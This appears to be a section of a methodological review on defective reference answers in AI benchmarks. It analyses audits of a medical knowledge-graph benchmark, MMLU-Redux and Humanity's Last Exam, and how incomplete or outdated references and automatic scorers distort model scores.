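### Separating the references' errors from the scorer's

The keyword scorer matched Stinard's judgment on only 130 of 240 answers. It rejected 97 that Stinard thought deserved at least partial credit and accepted 13 that Stinard thought deserved none. Stinard attributes 63% of the wrong rejections and 85% of the wrong acceptances to defective references, or about 72 of the 110 disagreements.

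Defective references appear to explain only some of the scorer's 110 disagreements with Stinard. The scorer disagreed with Stinard on 38 of the 106 records with fully correct references, or 36%. At the same rate, it would have disagreed on about 48 of the other 134 records even if their references had been correct. It actually disagreed on 72, so the defects account for an estimated 24 disagreements. This estimate assumes that the scorer would do equally well on both groups of questions if all the references were correct, which may not be true.

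The scoring rules give firmer evidence. For uncertainty, family history and conditional questions, the scorer doesn't use the reference. It accepts any answer that contains one of the category's keywords, such as "if" or "pending" for a conditional question, unless it classes the answer as a refusal. These three categories account for 43 of the 97 wrong rejections, so a wrong reference cannot have caused those 43. Yet Stinard attributes only 36 of the 97 to the scorer.

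For current-state and historical questions, the scorer checks for words such as "current", "active" or "resolved" but not what status the answer gives the condition. The answer "not found in current records" therefore passes when the reference lists a condition as currently active. These two categories account for another 27 wrong rejections. Correcting a reference from "resolved" to "active" would probably have prevented few of them.

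Negation, the largest category, has a different problem. Stinard tested a condition with no language model, in which the software returned facts directly from the graph. For more than 98% of questions, it found nothing and returned a stock message beginning with "No". The scorer treated "No" as a negation, so this condition scored 99.1% on the negation questions, compared with 81.8% for the routed system.

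Changing the scorer also changed the size of the main result. An earlier version often marked refusals such as "insufficient information in the notes" correct because they contained words on its lists. It gave the model alone about 50% and the routed system about 76%, a gain of roughly 26 points. The current version counts most refusals as wrong, which lowered the model's score to 21.8% and the routed system's to 68.5%. Although neither system had improved, the gain grew to 47 points.

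The scoring of those refusals is debatable. A model without the patient's records is right to say it lacks the information, but its answer is no use to a doctor. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers and gave some credit for reasonable hedging, the gain was 28.5 points. However, it was judging its own answers, and on a pilot set of 30 it agreed with the physician only 56.7% of the time.

### Whether defective references could reverse the comparison

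Stinard argues that the defects are "less likely to reverse the direction" of the comparison because they belong to the questions and not to either condition. In support, Stinard reports that the gain in physician-rated accuracy rises from 35.0 points on all the audited questions to 41.4 on the records with correct references, and concludes that the defects hide part of the benefit. Stinard accepts that they distort absolute scores and the results for some categories.

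The rise is more simply explained by the different mix of questions. Both figures come from a physician who judged the answers with access to the patients' discharge summaries, so a wrong reference did not automatically lower either condition's score. No change question had a correct reference, so the second figure excludes that whole category, the only one in which the routed system had no lead in fully correct answers. Removing only the change questions, while keeping all the other questions with defective references, already raises the gain to 41.0 points.

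Stinard also points out that the 54 earlier corrections raised every model's score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points and left the differences between conditions intact. But scores from a scorer that often ignores the reference would be just as stable, however bad the references were.

The physicians' ratings are better evidence for the direction of the result. The routed system does better overall on both the physicians' ratings and the keyword scorer, and it is ahead in every category except change on Stinard's ratings. So the defects probably did not reverse the overall comparison between retrieval and no retrieval, though they could have affected the size of the difference.

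The effects of wrong references would cancel out of the comparison only if both conditions matched those references equally often. They may not, because the routed system and the references seem to depend on the same software. Stinard describes a single labelling program, attributes the largest group of defective references to it, and says that its labels go directly into the retrieval system. When the model answers alone, it never sees those labels, so it has less opportunity to repeat their mistakes.

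There is some direct evidence that the system and the references shared mistakes. A version of the system that used the labels without routing found "history of depression" in a patient's records and concluded that the depression was no longer active, the same misreading that made many of the references wrong. The system and the references also both confused patients' diseases with their relatives'. Eight references attributed a relative's disease to the patient, and fixing a similar fault in the graph raised the family history score of an earlier version of the system by 10 points. Removing those eight references changed the measured gain only from 40.0 to 39.5 points.

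On historical questions, however, the routed system mostly avoided the references' mistakes. Stinard rated 86.7% of its answers fully correct, even though nearly two-thirds of the reference answers were not fully correct. The model could also read passages from the original notes, which may have helped it ignore a misleading label. Shared software could give the routed system undeserved credit, but the audit doesn't establish how often that happened.

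The defects matter more for a closer comparison in the same paper. A model with no access to a patient's records is easy to beat, and ordinary retrieval, which finds relevant passages without a graph or routing, already scored 50.8%. The case for EpiKG's design depends on its lead over ordinary retrieval, which was 8.8 points on 362 questions when the system had to guess the question type. The paired test for that lead (p = 0.002) accounts only for chance, not for defects in the reference answers.

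No physician reviewed the answers from ordinary retrieval, so EpiKG's lead over it depends entirely on the keyword scorer. About half of the references for those questions are probably defective. If the two systems were equally good on the sound items, EpiKG's rate of earning credit on the defective ones would need to be only about 17 percentage points higher to produce the whole lead. A system whose answers tend to repeat the scorer's keywords could plausibly achieve that. Giving the model all of the patient's notes, with no retrieval, scored 59.2% on the full benchmark, one point below EpiKG with guessed question types.

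### Three reviewers and three different gains

Stinard and the two outside physicians each rated the same 100 answers to 50 questions, one per question from each condition. The table shows the share each reviewer rated fully correct.

| Reviewer | Model alone | Routed system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stinard | 28% | 64% | 36 points |
| Outside senior physician | 24% | 54% | 30 points |
| Outside resident | 64% | 66% | 2 points |
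| Majority of the three | 40% | 64% | 24 points |

The reviewers accepted nearly the same number of the routed system's answers, but the resident accepted more than twice as many of the answers from the model alone as either senior physician did. Stinard attributes this to a difference in calibration, because the resident used the "partially correct" grade only 10 times, while the senior physicians used it 22 and 29 times. The resident may also have accepted sensible refusals that the seniors considered unhelpful. The reviewers received written instructions but had no joint practice session before the review.

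The resident's result doesn't rule out an advantage for the routed system, since a sample this size can reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more. But the result deserves some weight, because the resident was the only reviewer with no previous relationship to Stinard. Leaving out the change questions raises the gain in the resident's review to 6.8 points, which chance could still easily explain.

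For the main result, Stinard excluded the author's own ratings and counted an answer as correct only if both outside physicians rated it fully correct. The model alone answered 12 of the 50 questions correctly and the routed system answered 23, a gain of 22 percentage points (95% interval 5.1 to 31.5). The two differed on 19 questions, with the routed system correct on 15 and the model alone correct on 4 (p = 0.019).

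Under the unanimous rule, the stricter reviewer largely determines the result. The senior physician accepted 39 answers and the resident accepted 35 of those, so the joint result is close to the senior's alone. If approval from either physician is enough, the gain falls to 10 points. Under a majority vote of all three reviewers that also counts partly correct answers, the gain is 12 points and no longer significant (p = 0.18). Stinard chose the unanimous rule as the main test after the ratings were complete, in response to criticism that the author had too many roles. No analysis had been preregistered.

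That criticism was reasonable. Stinard designed the benchmark, built the system under test, generated and corrected the references, and did the main audit. Stinard also founded Sulci.ai, a start-up exploring commercial uses of technology derived from EpiKG, although the paper reports that no commercial relationship funded the work. Hiding the condition labels offers only partial protection, because the routed system's answers tend to be more structured and a reviewer who knows the system could recognise them.

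Stinard has released the questions, references, model answers and physicians' ratings, so others can repeat most of these calculations, but they can't yet compare the scores with scores from a fully corrected answer key. Stinard drafted new references for 46 of the 55 questions that needed them but did not re-score any condition, choosing to keep the public version fixed and save the corrections for a later release. The remaining 280 questions have not had the same review, and most are in categories where about half or more of the audited references were defective.

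## Expert audits of MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

Auditing a general exam takes experts from every subject it covers, whereas physicians can audit a medical benchmark by themselves. Experts have audited two well-known general exams, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) and Humanity's Last Exam. MMLU has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects and was for years the usual test of a model's general knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam followed in 2025, after models had passed 90% on MMLU. About 6% of MMLU's questions are defective. Estimates for Humanity's Last Exam are several times higher, and the best models now score close to the maximum that those estimates allow.

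### Checking 5,700 MMLU questions

Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, and the benchmark's makers documented little of the process. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random questions from each subject, and 14 experts checked them all. The resulting dataset is called MMLU-Redux.

Each expert checked, in order, whether the question was clear and complete, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the key named that option. The first failed check determined the error type. The experts also searched for each question online. If they found its source, they compared the source's answer with MMLU's, but they could overrule both. Otherwise they looked for evidence in textbooks and on official websites. They could see MMLU's answer throughout, so anchoring may have led them to miss some errors.

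Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions are defective, weighting each subject by its size, with a margin of error of about one percentage point from sampling alone. Unclear questions are the largest group (2.47% of MMLU), followed by questions with several correct options (1.54%), questions whose key names the wrong option (1.42%), questions with no correct option (0.62%) and questions with unclear options (0.44%).

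Three annotators also judged the same questions in five of the worst subjects. Their agreement on whether a question was defective ranged from a kappa of 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic, where an expert can prove the answer.

### Where MMLU's defects are

The seven worst subjects had very different problems. The table gives the number of defective items among the 100 checked in each.

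| Subject | Defective | Unclear question or options | No correct option | Several correct options | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 33 |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| College chemistry | 25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Professional law | 18 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Human sexuality | 17 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Business ethics | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal logic | 13 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

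Nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics, had no defects at all in their 100 questions.

Many of the wrong virology answer keys belong to easy questions, such as one asking for a description of a pandemic. Gema and colleagues therefore suspect that the benchmark makers' software misread the source, which was usually a virology textbook. In another wrong key, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. In college chemistry, the software sometimes split a multi-line question, turned its second half into option A and dropped option D. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing from the question.

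Virology has the highest defect rate, but professional law has more defective questions because it has 1,534 questions to virology's 166. At the rates in the sample, law accounts for about 276 of the roughly 910 defective questions in MMLU, and virology for about 95. The law questions are based on US rules but don't mention the jurisdiction, which is probably why so many have more than one defensible answer.

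### Rank changes that depend on three questions

Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models' scores before and after removing the defective items. The most striking rank change was in virology, where Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first, but this change depends on very few questions.

Only 43 of the 100 virology questions were sound. Llama's score of 0.93 on those is 40 correct answers, the same as three other models. GPT-4 scored lowest of the ten models with 0.86, or 37 correct answers, so the whole ranking spans three questions. Llama's two ranks also come from different lists. It was 16th on a public leaderboard of more than 50 models and first among these ten. Before the correction, it was eighth among the same ten.

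Wrong reference answers affected the original ranking. If the 100 questions are typical of the subject, Llama matched the answer key on about 30% of the defective virology items and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 37%. Claude's original three-point lead came entirely from those items, since it was one question behind on the sound ones.

Defective questions can't explain GPT-4's drop in human sexuality, where it scores 0.91 on all questions but 0.43 on the sound ones, falling from fifth place to last of the ten models. A model that answers 91% of the subject's 131 questions correctly makes 12 mistakes. Of the 100 questions checked, 83 were sound, and even if all 12 mistakes fell on those 83, the model would still score 86%. Defects also can't explain why two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro rise from 0.37 and 0.40 to 0.94 and 0.95. The two sets of scores must come from different model outputs. A content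 filter that blocked questions about sex in one run but not the other would produce this pattern, though Gema and colleagues don't give a cause. They cite GPT-4's drop as evidence that MMLU's errors are a critical issue, but it doesn't support that conclusion.

They also found that in professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on defective items as on sound ones, and sometimes better. They suggest that the models had memorised the keys. A simpler explanation is that most of the defective items in both subjects have several correct options, so a model that chooses a correct answer may still match the key.

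MMLU-Redux is now mainly of historical interest. Its annotators suggested corrected answers for some items but did not change MMLU's own labels, and the 8,342 questions they did not review remain open for volunteers to check. Some of the errors carried over into MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The best models now score above 90% on MMLU, close to the 93.5% a model would get from the sound questions alone, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis leaves MMLU out of its main index, although its multilingual index still uses Global-MMLU-Lite, a descendant with about 400 questions per language.

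### Biology and chemistry in Humanity's Last Exam

In 2025, staff at FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed puzzling reference answers while testing their tools on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They and a team of biologists and chemists then used the tools to compare the answers and the contributors' reasoning with published research. Peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted the reference answer for 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions in those subjects.

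One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson, but physicists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists consider it too reactive to be noble, and that published tallies of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

Another question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the US pharmacy standard as applying the one-hour limit to vials and requiring staff to use ampoules immediately. A slide from a California pharmacy board meeting may have misled the question's writer, and FutureHouse found that AI research tools often take the same wrong answer from it. Web search can therefore help a model get credit for a wrong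 answer on this question, which would make search look more useful than it is.

FutureHouse blames the selection of questions that models failed and the five-minute limit on reviewers' checks.

FutureHouse calls its margin of 3.7 points a 95% interval, but that looks too narrow. A random sample would need about 580 questions to achieve it, which is more than a quarter of the exam's 2,158 text-only questions and implausibly many for two of its smaller subjects. If 3.7 points is instead the standard error, the sample would be about 150 questions and the 95% interval would run from roughly 22% to 36%.

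The exam's makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. They said the rate would be 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. Most of the difference between the two audits may therefore come from how many experts had to object before a question counted as defective.

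The exam's makers also argued that 18% is normal for difficult material, since physicians often disagree about complex cases. That may be true, but it doesn't make the questions usable. The makers themselves told reviewers to look for questions with a single, objectively correct answer. If experts can't agree on the answer, a model's failure to match it is weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge.

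### The Alibaba audit of the whole exam

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to produce HLE-Verified. In the first stage, outside experts judged each problem, answer and rationale (the written solution). Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the reference. In-house experts then confirmed an item only if they found no fault in the problem or answer and no serious ambiguity. They confirmed 668 items.

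The second stage covered items that looked faulty but repairable. Two outside teams independently proposed corrections, and language models suggested more. In-house experts then selected or combined these proposals to produce a final version, which had to preserve what the question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed undecided because the experts disagreed or lacked the necessary knowledge or sources.

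The 73% of items that were not confirmed are not necessarily defective. Many of the revised items had faults only in the rationale, which a scorer never reads. We can estimate from model scores how many had a change to the problem or answer. For five of the seven models with published results, the gain on the whole exam is almost exactly 26% of the gain on the items with such a change, so these items must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. If questions with pictures are similar, about 650 of the 1,143 revised items had a change to the problem or answer.

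Of the nineteen faults in the team's classification, five concern problems and four concern answers. A problem can be ambiguous, rest on a factual error, lack necessary information, conflict with accepted theory or contain garbled notation. An answer can be incorrect, incomplete, too vague to check or badly formatted. Incorrect answers were the most common answer fault in every subject, ranging from around 70% of answer faults in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The most common problem fault differed between subjects. Garbled notation accounted for 95% of problem faults in computer science, while ambiguous or contradictory wording accounted for 57% in physics.

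Zhai and colleagues also report error rates by subject, but only for the items they did not confirm in the first stage. Among those, 38.2% of answers in biology and medicine were wrong, as were 36.8% in mathematics. If the team confirmed about the same share of items in every subject, about 28% of all answers in biology and medicine and 27% in mathematics were wrong. The figure for biology and medicine is close to FutureHouse's 29%, although the two teams used different methods.

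The lower rates of valid answers in physics, engineering and the humanities reflect the limits of the audit more than the quality of the questions. Reviewers judged the answer valid for fewer than 30% of the unconfirmed items in each subject, but they were unable to judge most of the rest. The second stage also excluded engineering and the humanities, on the grounds that their answers are harder to verify objectively.

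### Where the gains came from

Zhai and colleagues report that eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty problem or answer. Their results table covers seven of the models on text-only questions. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming the revised items are 26% of the exam.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Revised items, original | Revised items, revised | All other items |
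|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

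The corrections leave the order of the models almost unchanged, but the models' accuracy on the repaired items is surprisingly similar. Gemini 3 Pro is twice as accurate as Grok 4.1 Fast on the other items, yet only six percentage points ahead on the repaired ones. It seems nearly all the models can answer a little under half of the repaired items, and few can answer the rest.

The gain has two likely explanations. The first is that the exam's filter let in easy questions with wrong keys. Even a weak model should get such questions right once the keys are corrected, and in that case the gain is genuine. The second is that the audit moved the keys towards the answers models tend to give. Models' repeated attempts helped to identify suspect items, and models also proposed repairs. If several models share a misconception, experts who repeatedly see the same wrong answer may accept it.

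One of the published repairs could support either explanation. The question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a quick draft model proposes text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips introduce small numerical differences between the two computations. The corrected answer is exactly 1. Zhai and colleagues argue that the original confused a theoretical property with a hardware effect. They are right in theory, but if the question's writer was asking about a real system, the original answer was defensible, and the repair replaced it with the textbook answer that a model is likely to give.

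Other repairs changed the question itself. In a chemistry item about a complex of three proteins and three lipids, the stated molecular masses contradicted each other, so no answer was possible. With the corrected masses, a solver can calculate the lipid's mass and use it to identify the lipid. A model's correct answer to the revised question does not establish that its answer to the original was graded incorrectly.

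Zhai and colleagues do not report separate gains for items with only a new answer and items with a rewritten problem. But they found far fewer faults in problems than in answers, so new answers probably account for most of the gain. Regrading the original outputs on items where only the answer changed would measure the effect of new answers directly. Testing whether the new answers are right would require experts to solve a random sample without seeing the old or new answers, as physicians did for 50 MedCalc-Bench items.

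The audit doesn't appear to favour Alibaba's own models. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, near the bottom of the range of gains. However, its original scores are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets of items, which may be a copying error.

### Do models notice a faulty question?

Zhai and colleagues also asked whether models are less confident when a question is faulty. On items with a faulty problem, every model's average stated confidence rose after the repair, by 1.8 to 11.1 points, but confidence on the whole exam barely changed. A rise of a few points is small, although they describe the link between confidence and errors as strong. Models mostly stayed confident on questions with no proper answer. A repair that made a question easier would also raise confidence, even if the original had been sound.

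The models' calibration error, which measures the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, fell much more. For GPT-5.2 it dropped from 63 to 28 on the revised items, mostly because accuracy rose by 38 points and not because the model estimated its own knowledge better. A model that assigns about 80% confidence to answers the scorer almost always rejects looks badly overconfident, even if those answers are right.

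### HLE-Diamond and the latest scores

The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. They cleaned and updated the original questions with help from research communities. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its main index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in the firm's tests, which don't allow tools. That score isn't comparable with the firm's scores on the original exam, because 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions include pictures and the firm used only text questions from the original exam.

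Developers still report results on the original benchmark. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. The best model scored 40% when Zhai and colleagues ran their tests, so the highest possible score was not yet a concern.

The table compares 74.2% with the ceiling each audit implies (100% minus the defect rate). The first three rows apply defect rates from biology, chemistry and health to the whole exam, though those rates may be too high or too low for other subjects.

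| Basis for the defect rate | Defect rate | Ceiling | What a score of 74.2% requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' review | 18% | 82% | 90% of sound questions correct, with no wrong references matched |
| Makers' review, one objection enough | 25% | 75% | 99% of sound questions correct, with no wrong references matched |
| FutureHouse | 29% | 71% | All sound questions correct and 11% of wrong references matched |
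| HLE-Verified, changed problem or answer | 26% | 74% | All sound questions correct and 1% of wrong references matched |
| HLE-Verified, undecided items also defective | 54% | 46% | All sound questions correct and 52% of defective references matched |

The last row is implausible unless the model had access to the answers, so most of the undecided items probably have usable reference answers. The other rows are possible. The seven models in the Alibaba study matched between 8% and 20% of the original references on items the team later changed, partly because some of those references were badly formatted or incomplete rather than wrong. If Fable 5.2 matches 20% of the defective references, its score implies that it answers between 86% and 96% of the sound questions correctly, depending on which of the first four rates is right. Search tools could raise the match rate further by finding the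 exam's published answers or the sources that misled the question writers.

The exam has also changed since Phan and colleagues released it in January 2025 with 3,000 questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a version with 2,700, and the current version has 2,500. Scale AI removed questions whose answers were easy to find by web search and replaced some of them from a reserve pool. Answers that are easy to find are also easy to check, so this step may have removed mostly sound questions and slightly raised the share of defective ones. The Alibaba audit used 2,500 questions, so its rates are the safest to apply to recent scores, unless the exam's makers have corrected many answers since.

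Even at the lowest estimate, 18% of the original exam's reference answers are defective. If a model scoring 74.2% matches none of them, it can gain at most 7.8 points, and about 70% of the answers it loses marks for are on defective questions.

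## Correct answers missing from the reference

Even when the stored answer is correct, a model can lose marks for giving another correct answer that the reference doesn't list. Audits of stored answers often miss these omissions, so most evidence of them comes from people rejudging outputs that a scorer had rejected.

The first three examples in the table come from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023). The Super Bowl question comes from *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021), and the population question comes from *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025).

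| Why answers differ | Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | When was the Canadian Pacific Railway started and finished? | Between 1881 and 1885 | Started in 1881 and finished in 1885 |
| Level of detail | When was the 50th star added to the US flag? | 1960 | July 4, 1960 |
| Several valid answers | What was Beijing previously known as? | Peking | Jicheng |
| Ambiguous question | Who has the most Super Bowl rings? | Tom Brady (players) | Pittsburgh Steelers (teams) |
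| Changed facts | What is the most populated country in the world? | China (formerly) | India (now) |

If a scorer rejects one of the railway answers because the reference has the other, the fault is in the scorer, not the reference. The same is true of "B. R. Ambedkar" and the Indian politician's full name, and more or less of the two flag dates. But nobody can tell from "Peking" alone that "Jicheng" is right, so that item needs a fuller reference. The population question has a worse problem than an incomplete reference, because its reference answer, "China", is now wrong.

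### A gain that looks like a loss

According to the formula for a single score, incomplete references lower a model's score by e(b − m). Here e is the share of items with incomplete references, and b − m is the share of those items on which the model gives a correct answer that the reference omits. The difference b − m depends on how the model answers as well as on how often its answers are correct.

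Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions about museums, and 40 ask for a painter whose work a museum owns. The reference lists one painter for each of these 40 questions, although the museum owns work by dozens. A model answering from memory usually names the most famous one, as the question's writer did. With a retrieved page of the museum's catalogue in the prompt, the model names whichever painter is on that page.

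| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Other questions (160), correct and credited | 120 | 128 |
| Painter questions (40), correct | 24 | 34 |
| Painter questions (40), credited | 20 | 8 |
| True accuracy | 72% | 81% |
| Measured accuracy | 70% | 68% |

Retrieval raises true accuracy by 9 points but lowers measured accuracy by 2, because the names missing from the reference lower measured accuracy by 2 points without retrieval and by 13 points with it.

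Newer documents can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong when the stored answer is old, and so can more detailed ones when the scorer accepts only a year. The same can happen when the documents and the reference answers come from different sources. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* reports that the answers in InfoSeek, a set of questions about pictures, come from the database Wikidata, but the systems under test search Wikipedia. A system can therefore find the right article, read it correctly and still be marked wrong when the two sources differ.

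### What people accepted in 2020 and 2023

EfficientQA was a 2020 competition for question-answering systems that had to fit into limited computer memory. Its questions were real Google searches, each with up to five reference answers. Three raters researched each question and rated the answers from eight systems as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect. Accuracy was 6 to 13 points higher than under exact match when only definitely correct answers counted, and 14 to 26 points higher when possibly correct answers counted too.

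The ratings changed the winner of the track for systems under 500 megabytes. By exact match, a system from University College London and Facebook beat one from Naver by 33.4% to 32.1%, but the raters put Naver's ahead, 42.2% to 39.4%. The London system finds the most similar question in a large store of questions and answers, some of them from the benchmark's own training data, and returns the stored answer. Naver's copies a phrase from Wikipedia. The London system's answers may therefore be closer in form to the references. Consistent with this, a smaller version of that system gained less from the ratings than any of the other seven systems.

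Min and colleagues also examined 50 questions on which raters had called a rejected answer definitely correct. In 60% the answer meant the same as the reference, and in 14% it was more or less specific. In 20% the question referred ambiguously to a person, thing or event, in 6% it was open-ended, and in 2% the reference was wrong. They report that the systems' ranking is unchanged when only unambiguous questions are counted, but their figures show one change, with the second- and third-placed systems swapping places.

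By 2023, language models had made the problem of correct answers missing from the reference much larger, because they tend to answer in sentences. Kamalloo and colleagues ran 12 models on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a benchmark built from Google searches. They judged the answers by hand, without knowing which model had produced an answer or whether it was the reference. Accuracy averaged 24 points higher under their judgments than under exact match.

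Two of the 12 were the same model, InstructGPT, prompted with and without 64 sample questions and answers from the benchmark's training data. The table also includes two automatic scorers. One is BEM, a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers, and the other is InstructGPT used as a judge.

| Scorer | Without samples | With samples | Gain from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6% | 33.9% | 21.3 points |
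| Human judgement | 71.4% | 75.8% | 4.4 points |
| BEM | 63.5% | 59.5% | −4.0 points |
| InstructGPT as judge | 77.1% | 67.8% | −9.3 points |

Most of the 21-point gain under exact match seems to come from the samples teaching InstructGPT to answer briefly. Exact match also ranked a specialised retrieval system first among the 12 systems, while people scored InstructGPT with samples nearly three points higher. The automatic scorers make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. Without samples, InstructGPT wrote longer answers that more often contained invented details, and the InstructGPT judge accepted 30 such answers that people had rejected.

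The effect of missing answers depends on the questions. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) ranked five systems by string matching and by human judgement. All five changed rank between the two methods on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, but none did on TriviaQA. TriviaQA's questions come from quiz writers, who usually add clues until only one answer fits, and this probably explains much of the difference.

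### Rejected answers and a model's confidence

Incomplete references can also affect decisions about when a model should decline to answer. Developers often ask a model how confident it is, adjust its stated confidence with a formula fitted to past results, and withhold answers whose adjusted confidence falls below a threshold. They choose the formula with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

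In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people judge two recent models' answers to factual questions. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. In one case, a model gave a correct answer with a confidence of 1.00, which a formula lowered to 0.72. Exact match marked the answer wrong, a score of 0, so the squared difference between confidence and score was 1.00 for the original confidence and 0.52 for the lowered one, and the formula appeared to help. With the right score of 1, the squared differences are 0 and 0.08, and the formula appears to hurt.

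Across all 141 answers, the adjusted confidence figures scored better than the unadjusted ones by 0.239 Brier points under exact match, but worse by 0.103 under human labels. Using the adjusted figures with a threshold of 0.8 would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test on new questions, the unadjusted figures still scored better under human labels, but only by 0.017, which could easily be chance.

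### What a model judge can and cannot repair

Kamalloo and colleagues found 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. About half differed from the reference only in wording, and 15% differed in level of detail. Another 21% answered questions with several valid answers, and 14% involved an ambiguous question or a wrong reference. When used as judges, InstructGPT rejected 149 of the 493 and GPT-4 rejected 137. Both accepted most of the answers that differed in wording or detail, but rejected about half where the question had several valid answers. They did hardly better than exact match where the question was ambiguous or the reference wrong.

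Newer judges have the same limitation if they are given only the reference. Feng and colleagues tested judges on 26 answers that did not match the references but that their annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 for judges also given retrieved facts.

Human evaluators also mark correct answers wrong if they judge agreement with a reference instead of looking up the facts. The data behind *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* include labels made this way. After having annotators research 400 of the answers, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of those labelled incorrect are factually correct, and 4% of those labelled correct are factually wrong. Readers of a human evaluation therefore need to know whether the evaluators could overrule the reference.

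FactForm, the scorer that Feng and colleagues propose, accepts an answer that matches the reference and otherwise checks it against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so the answer can't influence which facts are retrieved. On new data, FactForm penalized correct answers by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for judges given only the references. It gave wrong answers 0.07 credit on average, about as much as the most lenient of those judges and more than the strictest (0.03).

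Some judge models depart from the reference even when told to follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade strictly against them. On science questions with plausible wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading against the reference fell from 99% to 77%. With randomly chosen wrong references, it fell from 98.5% to 50%. GPT-5 lost only one to two points.

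Mistakes in real references are more like the plausible ones, so even GPT-4o would usually follow them. When judges departed from a wrong reference, they mostly denied credit to answers that repeated it. That removes some undeserved marks but doesn't help a model that gave the right answer. Replacing a judge with one that follows references more closely can therefore change scores even if the models and references stay the same.

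### Outdated answers

Jiang and colleagues looked for outdated answers in five popular benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out questions whose answers change over time, then an automated web search to find the answers current in July 2025. The stored answer differed from the search result on 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, 28% in SelfAware, 37% in both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and 64% in BoolQ.

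The figures are probably too high. Annotators found that about 10% of the retrieved answers did not reflect the evidence, and a retrieved answer can also differ from the stored one because the stored one was wrong from the start. The BoolQ figure is especially doubtful because its questions have yes/no answers, so even answers chosen by coin toss would differ from the stored ones only about half the time.

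Jiang and colleagues also measured how often eight models were marked wrong for giving the current answer. The rates ranged from 8% to 24% of time-sensitive questions and were highest, on average, for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are affected more because their knowledge is more recent. But the search used GPT-4o-mini to extract the "current" answers and Qwen2.5-14B to decide when to search further, so the high rates for these two models may simply reflect agreement with their own mistakes. Release dates also fit the explanation poorly, since Llama 3.2 had a lower average rate than Llama 2, which is more than a year older.

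Old documents can make a condition look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues tested models on BoolQ questions with and without the Wikipedia passage that comes with each one. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the search results 2.7 points more often than with the stored answers. With the passage, it agreed with the search results 12.2 points less often than with the stored answers. The benefit of the passage therefore looks about 15 points larger when measured against the stored answers than against the search results, though errors in the search results could account for part of that difference.

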